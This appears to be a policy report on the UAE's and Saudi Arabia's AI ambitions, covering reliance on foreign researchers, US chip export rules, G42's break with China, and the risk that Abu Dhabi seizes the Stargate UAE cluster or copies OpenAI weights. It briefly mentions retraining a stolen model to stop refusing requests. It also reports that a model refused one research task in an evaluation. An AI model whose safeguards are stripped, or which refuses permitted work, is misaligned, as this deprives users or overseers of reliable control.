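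An ordinary work visa in the Gulf depends on the job, which makes moving there risky for a family. The UAE has loosened this link for skilled people. Its golden visa lets scientists stay for ten years, and its Green Visa, introduced in 2022, lets skilled workers sponsor themselves. Another visa gives jobseekers up to 120 days to look for work. Saudi Arabia opened its premium residency scheme to people with special talents in 2024. Foreigners still rarely get citizenship. The UAE has allowed officials to nominate foreign scientists for it since 2021, and Saudi Arabia grants it to selected experts by royal decree, but neither has a routine path like that of the United States, where most permanent residents can apply after five years.

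### Graduates and citizens

Most MBZUAI graduates stay in the UAE, at least at first. Arabian Business reported that 91% of the 52 students in its first class, which graduated in 2023, would remain in the country. MBZUAI now says that nearly 80% of its graduates stay for work in their first year. The figures measure slightly different things, and neither shows how many graduates are still there five years later.

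Many of those who stay do not go into research. Members of the class of 2026 took jobs at the state oil company ADNOC and at Presight, a data analytics company in the G42 group, as well as at Meta and Tesla. Only 11 of the 140 graduates that year received PhDs, according to Sharjah 24's *Khaled bin Mohamed attends MBZUAI 2026 graduation ceremony* (2026). The supply of researchers should grow, because more than 40 of the PhD students who started in August already had a master's degree from the university.

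Few of the graduates so far are citizens. Emiratis made up 13% of the students in 2022, according to MBZUAI (2022), and eight of the first 52 graduates. The first Emirati to earn a PhD there, a member of Dubai Police, did so in 2025 (Alzaabi, 2025, *‘A moment of pride’*). Emiratis were the largest national group among the students who arrived in August 2026, but the class came from more than 50 countries, so they may still be a small minority. The university has also started a fellowship for Emirati AI researchers, and its first holder will study at Oxford (Christou, 2026, *MBZUAI fellowship puts Emiratis at forefront of AI research*). At this rate, Abu Dhabi will need foreigners to run its large training projects well into the 2030s.

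### Why dependence on foreigners could hold the Gulf back

Much of what a training team knows is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. The K2 Team learned when to abandon a failing run and how far back to restart it. Its papers and code preserve some of this, but someone has to recognise the next failure when it does not look like the earlier ones. If the six people who worked across most of K2-V2 left together, the next large run would take longer, even with the papers and code still available.

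TII has already seen people who worked on Falcon leave. Several of them worked for LightOn, a French company that helped TII build the models. Three of these, Julien Launay, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow, founded Adaptive ML in 2023. Guilherme Penedo, lead author of the RefinedWeb paper, joined Hugging Face and led the work on FineWeb, a much larger public data set. TII has not released a model as large as Falcon 180B since. The departures may not be the reason, because TII may have preferred small models, which are cheaper. Some of the expertise returned to Abu Dhabi through open publication when the K2 Team drew on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, to select the best web pages for K2-V2.

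Governments can also stop their citizens from helping other countries. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle charges that they had provided hacking services to an Emirati company without an export licence. The following year the American government required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese plants make advanced chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States.

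A restraint agreement could use the same tool by requiring members to forbid their citizens from working on training runs above the agreed limit. This could shut down a programme in the UAE, which depends on foreign researchers, even without restrictions on chips. It would have little effect on China, which has plenty of its own researchers.

American laboratories also depend on immigrants. The Global AI Talent Tracker, compiled by the research group MacroPolo, covers researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. Among the top fifth of these researchers, 38% of those working in the United States had taken their first degree in China and 37% in America. So reliance on foreign-born scientists does not keep a country from the frontier. But a researcher who leaves OpenAI will often join Anthropic, Google or a start-up a few miles away, so the country keeps the skill, whereas one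 who leaves MBZUAI has few local alternatives and may well go abroad. Many immigrants to America also become citizens.

A frontier programme may need only a few hundred specialists. DeepSeek came close to the best American models of its time with about 150 technical staff. Abu Dhabi could afford the salaries, since paying 300 people $2 million a year each would cost $600 million, and MGX's first fund is about eighty times as large. But people with the right experience are scarce, and many hold shares in their current employers that are worth more than such a salary. A Gulf laboratory would also have to recruit most of its team from abroad, whereas DeepSeek recruited mainly from Chinese universities.

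The evidence suggests that a frontier AI programme would be possible but fragile. With enough chips, Abu Dhabi could probably assemble a team for one very large training run. To stay at the frontier, it would have to keep that team for years, which would be hardest during a dispute with the United States, when American staff would be under pressure to leave.

### Chinese researchers and access to American chips

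China is the obvious source of more scientists. By MacroPolo's count, 47% of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 earned their first degree there. But hiring Chinese scientists can create problems with the US government. American export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export to that person's home country, so employing them can affect a Gulf university's chances of buying chips.

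KAUST researchers built an Arabic language model, AceGPT, with two Chinese institutions in Shenzhen, and in 2023 the Financial Times reported fears inside the university that it would lose access to American chips because of such ties. In Abu Dhabi, American concern has mostly been about companies. Ray and colleagues quote the chairs of two congressional committees, who warned in July 2024 that technology from Microsoft's partnership with G42 could reach the Chinese Communist Party.

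Nationality is poor evidence that someone works for a foreign government, and American laboratories employ many Chinese-born scientists themselves. But a Gulf state that wants both American chips and Chinese researchers has to satisfy officials in Washington, who may not accept that argument. If it turns Chinese applicants away, it has to compete harder for researchers from other countries.

### Hiring since the war began

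The war with Iran gave foreign staff a new reason to leave, and employers across the region slowed recruitment. In June, Lacerda (2026) warned in *Could a hiring freeze in the Gulf create a talent crisis?* that some posts were too important to leave vacant for long. A month later, Nagraj (2026) reported in *Hiring in the UAE ‘temporarily’ down, but likely to pick up soon* that demand had held up in some fields, including technology.

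Staff and student numbers at MBZUAI are mostly reassuring. Twenty-four professors joined between January and August 2026. The university had earlier counted 116, so if that was the total in January, none had left by August. But professors usually arrange a move many months ahead, so most of these recruits had probably accepted before the first strikes. Student numbers are a better test, because students could still have stayed away. More than 400 new students arrived in August, about as many as the year before. The graduate intake fell from more than 300 in 2025 to a little over 260, and the university made up the difference with undergraduates. The war may have deterred some applicants, or the university may have chosen to admit fewer graduate students.

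*UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (Jassem, 2026), however, reported in June that the country ranked second in the world for net AI talent migration (arrivals minus departures). Such rankings usually use the previous year's data, so this one probably describes the position before the war. In October, *Universities in UAE enjoy enrolment surge* (Christou, 2026) described growing enrolment across the country's universities while fewer Gulf students went to Britain. Neither report shows whether experienced model builders, perhaps a few dozen people, are staying. A handful of resignations among them would barely change the university's totals but could delay its next model by months.

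### AI systems as a substitute for scientists

A laboratory that is short of scientists can give more of the work to AI. Models already write most of the code for experiments at the leading companies. Deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them is harder. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured that ability separately by giving a model a research problem in an area such as selecting training text or fine-tuning. The model could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of chip time.

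Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had them work under the same conditions. They used the best human attempt on each of the eight tasks as the standard. If that expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and the model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. This is close to what a Gulf laboratory with plenty of money but few experienced researchers needs. On tasks like these, the model could replace some of the laboratory's scarcest staff and make better use of each chip.

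Frontier research is messier than the test's tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier for an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the best humans at telling a real improvement from random variation. The test included nothing like keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks, and much of a training team's tacit knowledge is about how to do that.

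Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so this result is weaker evidence for the value of human scientists than it seems. A follower such as MBZUAI can also make a lot of progress by combining known methods well.

Choosing what to work on is a separate skill, and models seem weaker at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. The proposals were all about AI safety, so the result may not apply to research on building more capable models, but it suggests that Abu Dhabi would still need a few senior people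 to set the direction.

The best AI models for doing research are American products, which is the more serious limitation for the Gulf. Anthropic makes both Opus 5.5 and the model that ran the experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve users in China, and they could do the same to a Gulf state if the US government asked. A supplier can also block particular kinds of work. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and a company could deliberately train a model to refuse research that an agreement prohibited.

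Chinese open-weight models would keep running after a cutoff, but relying on them would put a laboratory at a disadvantage. Since December 2025 the best multiplier has doubled about every three months. If that pace continued, a laboratory using a model six months behind the leaders' would get about a quarter of the leaders' multiplier. Any shortage of chips would set it back further.

A restraint agreement that gave the Gulf states access to the best models would also give them systems that could do the work of a research staff, unless the supplier prevented the models' use for AI development. Such a restriction would be hard to enforce, because much of the work in training a model looks like ordinary programming and data analysis. Inspectors would also learn less from counting scientists, since a team of 40 with good AI systems might do what once took several hundred people, so they would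 have to monitor the chips and how people used them.

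## How the UAE gave up Chinese technology to get American chips

Abu Dhabi has already accepted foreign limits on its AI industry in return for access to American chips. G42 began dropping Chinese suppliers in 2023 and later offered to let American officials see who uses its chips. In July 2026 the US government let G42 buy the most advanced chips without a licence. The deal restricted which partners the UAE could choose much more than which models it could train.

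### The licence requirement and G42's break with China

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies could still try to get them through other countries, so a year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued wider rules. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the rules as an attempt to close loopholes. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send the chips to dozens more countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. BIS chose the countries from existing lists, and these two were in D:4, a group it had drawn up over concerns about missile technology.

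G42's ties to China complicated its bid for American chips. It used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology company under American sanctions, and its investment fund owned shares in Chinese companies, including TikTok's parent, ByteDance. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In February 2024 the company said it had sold its Chinese holdings. Soon afterwards, the press reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, was taking over the fund that had held them, so the emirate's ruling family may still have had investments in China.

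The UAE probably gave up little. American controls also limited what Huawei could manufacture, so China had few good AI chips to sell, and G42 could not have built a large data centre with Chinese chips.

### Microsoft's investment and its assurances

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined the board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also wrote an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement to accompany the investment, in consultation with both governments. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments. American officials therefore had to rely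 on Microsoft, which had money at stake in G42's success, rather than on Emirati courts.

Microsoft was also the first to benefit. By its own account, it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s (about 7,000 H100s) in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. In September 2025 it received licences to add nearly three times that amount, while G42 was still waiting for its own licences.

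### The diffusion rule and the May 2025 agreement

In its last days the Biden administration tried to replace case-by-case decisions with a worldwide system. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in January 2025, put countries into three tiers. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the middle tier, where each country could import roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and more if BIS approved particular data centre operators. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, including models that foreign companies trained on American chips.

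In May 2025, just before the president visited the Gulf, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

During the visit the two governments announced the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The UAE would buy American chips, align its security rules with American ones and invest in data centres and energy in the United States, as part of a wider pledge of $1.4 trillion. It would also host the Abu Dhabi campus, built with American companies. The full text does not appear to be public, so outsiders know the terms mainly from what each government has announced.

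The chips came slowly. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes months of disagreement within the US government. The State Department hinted at doubts about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, and the Commerce Department reportedly held back approvals until the Emiratis fulfilled their investment pledges.

BIS finally approved sales of Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, to G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain in November 2025. Press accounts differ on the number. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reported an authorisation of up to 35,000 chips "to both G42 and Humain", which could mean a shared total. But Just Security calculates that the chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. A GB300 draws two to three kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so that calculation works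 only if each company could buy about 35,000, for a total of up to 70,000.

A GB300 is two and a half times as fast as an H100, so 35,000 of them equal about 87,500 H100s. G42 could use them to repeat the training of Grok 4 in five or six months. It had asked for about 100,000 chips a year. By July 2026, more than two years after saying it had sold its Chinese shares, G42 had received only a first batch of undisclosed size, which the Emirati ambassador confirmed in May.

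### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, BIS removed the UAE from D:4 and from D:3, a similar group for chemical and biological weapons, and added it to A:5, which is mostly close American allies (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026).

Countries in A:5 can usually receive many controlled goods under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which replaces individual licences with record-keeping and other conditions. They can also normally import AI chips without a licence. BIS gave the UAE both privileges, but only for a list of approved buyers.

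| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips | Military and other sensitive goods |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Exception available |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | Exception not available |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Exception available |
| MGX | Licence needed, with a promise of favourable review | Exception not available |
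| Other companies | Licence needed unless BIS approves them | Exception not available unless BIS approves them |

A seller can skip the licence only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. To join the list, a company applies to BIS, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. American bans on sales for certain weapons programmes and to blacklisted companies still apply to everyone.

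Much of the press coverage missed these limits. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* corrects reports that controlled goods had become licence-free for the whole country, and Baker McKenzie notes that chip sales still need a licence unless every end user has approval. Just Security's phrase "near-unfettered access" is accurate for G42 until April but too broad for the UAE as a whole.

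For the most powerful chips, the July rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement. BIS abolished that requirement in November 2026 and replaced it with narrower ones. The summary of the November rule does not mention the UAE. BIS probably did not mean to exempt every Emirati company from licensing, because it was tightening controls on diversion at the same time.

The April deadline pressures G42 to change its ownership. The rule requires G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again for approval, but does not define the term. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Shortly after the rule came out, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to Americans. A government whose top priority was an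 independent frontier programme would be reluctant to sell control of its main computing company.

The approval of government agencies, however, has no end date and allows an Emirati ministry to buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell it. It does not cover state-owned companies or organisations that receive government grants. MBZUAI is not on the list, and it is unclear whether a state-backed university counts as a government agency. But MBZUAI could probably rent computing power from Core42, because BIS has long treated renting differently from exporting.

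### How far the rule rewarded help in the war

BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's "key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American name for the campaign against Iran. It also cited trade, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's export controls. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presented the chips as a reward for the UAE's help in the war.

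This is only partly right. BIS linked the chip access to the May 2025 agreement, nine months before the war, and G42 already had a licence for 35,000 chips. The military goods are more clearly connected to the war, since BIS wrote that they would help Emirati forces support American interests in the region. The war probably explains the timing of the change and its extension to military goods better than it explains the decision to sell G42 chips. Freifeld (2026) also noted a commercial motive in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, because American technology companies stood to gain revenue.

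### Saudi Arabia still needs licences

The July rule changed only the UAE's status. Saudi Arabia remains in group D:4, and the November rule keeps the licence requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Humain therefore needs individual approvals for its planned purchases.

Just Security doubts that the difference will last and expects both Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment. If they do, the US will have to decide what it wants in return. Saudi Arabia made no comparable public break with China before its first approval, so it can cite less in its favor. But the UAE's example gives it a reason to hold back concessions until it knows what it will get for them.

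### What the UAE renounced and what it kept

G42 gave up Chinese hardware and its shares in Chinese companies. The UAE also committed very large sums to the United States, and in January 2026 it signed the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led initiative on the security of technology supply chains. "We are not hedging," said the ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba. In return, the UAE got Microsoft's investment, the campus, and access to advanced chips and weapons.

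The UAE has kept its wider relationship with China. Huawei supplies equipment for Emirati telephone networks, and a dispute over this helped stall the sale of American F-35 fighter jets in 2021. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments in July 2026 and no visible concessions over China or Russia. The bargain also did not stop the K2 Team at MBZUAI from using Chinese models as teacher models for K2 Horizon. The published commitments cover hardware, ownership and access to computers, while the exchange of models and training methods continues.

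No published term limits the size or capability of the models that the UAE trains itself. The July rule controls who may receive chips and bans some weapons-related uses, but it doesn't cap training compute. The repealed diffusion rule came closer, because it would have controlled where developers could send the weights of a very large closed model, but it would not have stopped G42 from training one. The unpublished parts of the licences, the Microsoft agreement or the May 2025 partnership could contain a limit, though neither government has announced one. The Microsoft agreement covers "responsible AI", which is broad enough to include such a limit.

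The UAE's willingness to make this bargain is only limited evidence that it would accept a restraint agreement. By trading a weaker supplier for a stronger one, it improved its chance of building a frontier model, whereas a restraint agreement would require it to give up that chance.

### How the United States checks compliance

American officials have several ways to check on the chips. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities on suspicious trade, and exporters must file records of their shipments. The November 2025 licences also carried "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department, but these no longer apply to chips that G42 buys without a licence.

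G42 is testing a more ambitious system, called the Common Operating Picture. The UAE Embassy describes it as a live record of who uses American chips in the country, with cryptography to track every job on a cluster and every token it processes. Software then checks users against American and Emirati law. On the embassy's page, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, praises the system and calls it a "voluntary framework". G42 could presumably withdraw, although withdrawing before April 2027 would endanger its approval.

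A system like this could help enforce a cap on training, because a frontier training run keeps tens of thousands of chips working together for months, which looks very different from answering millions of separate users. But inspectors would need a complete count of the chips and some assurance that the operator had not altered the records. G42 built its system to identify forbidden customers, and nobody has published a test of whether it could detect an authorised customer carrying out a forbidden training run.

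### Objections to the bargain

Critics worry most that China will benefit. Smugglers could move chips out of the UAE, or Chinese companies could rent them there. Renting was legal for years because BIS decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. Officials could still forbid it through conditions in a chip licence, but Just Security pointed out that those conditions stopped applying to Emirati buyers who no longer needed licences.

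Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). BIS, in its reply, pointed to the UAE's export controls and its cooperation against smuggling. Both have an interest in defending the arrangement, and neither fully addressed the rental problem.

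The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Operators now need a licence to use American chips to supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Those that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

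The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips could train a model the size of K2 Horizon's flagship in about three months, but would take more than 50 years to train Grok 4. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators.

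G42's remaining Chinese links are harder to assess. Just Security mentions reported ties to Huawei and warnings from American intelligence agencies about the UAE's broader relationship with China. Peng answers that G42 has spent more than two years building a record as a trustworthy partner. No public audit has established what links remain, and selling shares is weak evidence of a complete break, as Lunate's reported involvement shows.

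Another objection concerns President Trump's family. Before the November 2025 approvals, Sheikh Tahnoon, who is also the UAE's national security adviser, bought a $500 million stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump and Witkoff families. MGX used the company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that after BIS promised to look favourably on MGX's licence applications, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify.

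The White House has denied any conflict of interest and says that Trump's children manage his assets. The sequence of events does not show that the payments influenced the rule, since the war and the investment pledges could also explain it. But the sequence makes the UAE's position less secure, because a later administration could attribute the approvals to private dealings and reopen them.

Just Security's remaining criticism is that Washington gave away control over computing power, one of its most useful sources of influence, and asked for little in return. When each shipment needed a licence, officials could delay the next one until G42 met their demands, but chips that have already arrived are much harder to take back.

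The United States has kept more influence than this suggests. G42's approval expires in April unless BIS extends it, and BIS can remove other buyers from the list by issuing a new rule. In November, BIS also threatened to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion of its limits on Chinese access. A state that wants to stay near the frontier needs new chips every few years, so the threat of a cutoff remains serious. The threat would be weakest against a government that had already bought enough chips for one large training run and did not mind losing access afterwards, which is the case that matters most for breakout.

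### The bills before Congress

Congress may soon write some chip controls into law. In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Supporters were also trying to add the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, and China condemned the effort as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

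None of the three measures was law by 4 December 2026, but all were close. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval the sponsors needed, had agreed to add them to the final defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act mainly covers chip-making equipment and would press allies such as the Netherlands to match American restrictions on selling it to China. Neither act is aimed at the Gulf.

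The Chip Security Act could affect the UAE more. As introduced, the bill would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location and sellers to report signs of diversion. American officials could then check that chips were still in Abu Dhabi without relying on G42's voluntary system, though they could not tell from a chip's location who was using it or what it was being used to train.

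## Stargate UAE and the risk that a host takes over the computers

Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster of AI chips under construction near the city of Abu Dhabi, and the first part of a planned 5 GW campus. A three-month training run on the finished cluster could use more than a thousand times as much compute as any model Abu Dhabi has trained. The cluster is meant mainly for OpenAI, but because it will be in the UAE, the Emirati government could seize the chips, copy the models stored there, or press for a larger share of the computing time.

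### Who builds, owns and uses the cluster

The presidents of the UAE and the United States unveiled the campus in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build it on 26 square kilometres and several American companies would help operate it. The announcement reserved the computing capacity for large American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers", and the two governments promised to tighten checks on customers. This does not rule out G42, because its own cloud company, Core42, could be an approved provider.

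Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that G42's subsidiary Khazna is developing the first gigawatt, with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia taking part. Stargate UAE is named after Stargate, the venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank build data centres in the United States. When the partners announced the Abu Dhabi cluster, they said OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

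They did not say who would own the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in its directory of large data centres, names G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user. At an American Stargate site described in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, by contrast, Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI will use.

CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* quotes a promise from David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the computing in the UAE deal. That may be compatible with G42's ownership, though the two seem to conflict. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Stargate UAE is a fifth of the planned campus, so G42 could own all the chips there while American companies owned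 those in the rest of the campus. Nobody outside the deal can check this, because the governments have published few of its terms.

The first 200 megawatts (MW) were due in 2026, but there appears to be no public confirmation that they were running by early December. In September, The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that they would come online by the end of the year, and G42 said work was progressing as planned. On 17 November, a press release on IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), still described them as "supposed to be live this year".

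Epoch AI's entry, updated the next day, lists no working capacity. Epoch AI expects the first two buildings to open around 1 December. The latest satellite image in the entry is a year old, so neither the capacity figure nor the opening date is based on a recent observation. Epoch AI estimated the date by comparing the buildings with a similar data centre that was more than a year late in Ajman, another emirate.

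The full gigawatt would need about eight more buildings of the same size. Epoch AI saw no clear sign of them in November 2025, and its median estimate for completion is January 2028. It puts the total cost at $37.9 billion, compared with the $30 billion The Straits Times reported. Because of Iran's attacks, officials are reconsidering where to put the later phases of the campus, but they expect to finish the first gigawatt on the original site.

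### How large a model the cluster could train

Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 MW will hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s and the full gigawatt 2.02 million. The second figure is eight times the first, although the power is only five times as great, presumably because the later buildings would get newer chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each H100-equivalent, 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) on the first 200 MW would provide:

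253,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The same calculation works for other amounts of hardware, including the 35,000 Blackwell chips that Washington licensed for G42 in November 2025:

| Chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Time to repeat K2-V2 | Time to repeat Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 licensed GB300s | 87,500 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 40 hours | 165 days |
| First 200 MW | 253,000 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 14 hours | 57 days |
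| A fifth of the full gigawatt | 404,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 9 hours | 36 days |
| Full gigawatt | 2,021,000 | 6 × 10²⁷ | under 2 hours | 7 days |

Ninety days on the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would provide about 150 times the compute used for K2-V2, Abu Dhabi's largest training run so far, and 1.6 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

The leading models of late 2026 are harder to compare, because their developers do not publish training compute. Grok 4 appeared 28 months after GPT-4 and used about 25 times as much training compute, or roughly fourfold growth a year. If the leaders kept up that pace, their largest runs reached about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026 and will reach about 1.6 × 10²⁸ by January 2028. On this estimate, 90 days on the first 200 MW would provide less than a quarter of the compute needed to train a leading model now, and 90 days on the full gigawatt would provide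 about 40% of the compute needed when the cluster is finished. That is close enough for a team with good methods to produce a model near the frontier, though probably not the best one.

These figures are upper limits because they assume that every chip works on one job from the first day and that the job succeeds on the first attempt. A team that had never trained at this scale would first need weeks of smaller experiments. It would also lose time to failures, as the K2 Team did on a model trained with less than a three-hundredth of this compute. A first large run after a takeover would probably take six months to a year.

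### What the government would need after seizing the chips

Gaining physical control would be the easiest part of a takeover. The site is in Abu Dhabi, whose police could occupy it within hours, and a G42 subsidiary already runs the buildings. The Emiratis would also control the electricity and cooling.

Administrator access, which controls what programs run on the machines, would be harder to get. If OpenAI and Oracle operate the cluster, their staff hold that access and can use it from abroad. They could lock the accounts and erase the disks soon after the first sign of trouble. This would destroy data but leave the chips usable. G42's engineers could then reinstall the software, but a new cluster often takes weeks to run reliably, even with the supplier's help.

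Much of the software is freely available. Most laboratories train with open-source tools, the K2 Team has written its own training code, and copies of Nvidia's drivers (the programs that let other software use its chips) would already be on site. But Abu Dhabi lacks software that it has tested on something like 100,000 chips at once. Meta's report on Llama 3 lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or one about every three hours. A job on 100,000 equally reliable chips would stop about every half hour, so the software would have to find the fault and resume the run within minutes.

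Staff may be the most serious shortage. Only eight people handled training and infrastructure for K2-V2, and according to Just Security, G42 is short of talent and capacity compared with the large American cloud companies. Many of the engineers who know the Stargate cluster would work for the American companies that had just lost it. The government could stop foreign engineers from leaving the country, but it could hardly make them work well, and keeping them there would ruin the country's reputation as a place for foreigners to live.

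In the first few months after seizing a cluster, a host could probably finish one large run without new spare parts by taking parts from idle machines. Faulty chips and chip memory caused roughly 220 of the interruptions at Meta. Even if each of these faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost little more than 2% of its chips in 90 days. Broken switches, cables and cooling pumps would add to the losses, and after two or three years the chips would also be out of date.

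The government would still need the data and method for a run of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. MBZUAI has them for a model of about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the larger run would need roughly 50 trillion tokens. The K2 Team used half as many for its 32-billion-parameter model, and much of that text came from other companies' models. The team could repeat its data or generate more. But unless it could get the weights of a better model, it would have to learn how to train at the new scale during its only chance to do so.

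### Copying the weights

Model weights are a better target than chips for a government that wants capability quickly. Weights are files, and those of K2 Horizon's flagship would fit on a portable drive. A frontier model may be several times larger, but a few racks of chips could still run it, so the government would not need the Stargate cluster. Copying the weights could also stay secret, unlike seizing the chips.

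At least one OpenAI model is probably in the UAE already. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a system that helps Abu Dhabi's officials check permit applications, starting with those for food imports. The system runs through OpenAI's local inference service on chips inside the country, and those chips must hold the model's weights in memory to answer a question. It is not publicly known which model this is, which data centre holds it or how OpenAI protects the files.

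A stolen frontier model would be useful immediately. Emirati agencies could run it without restrictions from OpenAI, train it further on their own data, and train it to stop refusing certain requests. The K2 Team could also train its own models on the stolen model's outputs, as it already does with Chinese models. But the theft would not provide the methods used to build the model. The model would fall behind as OpenAI released new ones, and it could not by itself give Abu Dhabi a frontier programme.

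A site used for training would hold more valuable material, including unreleased models, training code and experimental results. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) therefore treats what a data centre will be used for as one of the main things to settle before building it abroad. Training can take place almost anywhere, so OpenAI could keep its most sensitive runs at home with little disadvantage.

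Others besides the UAE could steal the weights. Chinese intelligence, for example, might find them easier to reach in Abu Dhabi than in Texas. Just Security warns that the weights may become harder to protect because the July export rule reduced American officials' visibility into Gulf data centres and their legal authority over them.

### Renegotiating the host's share

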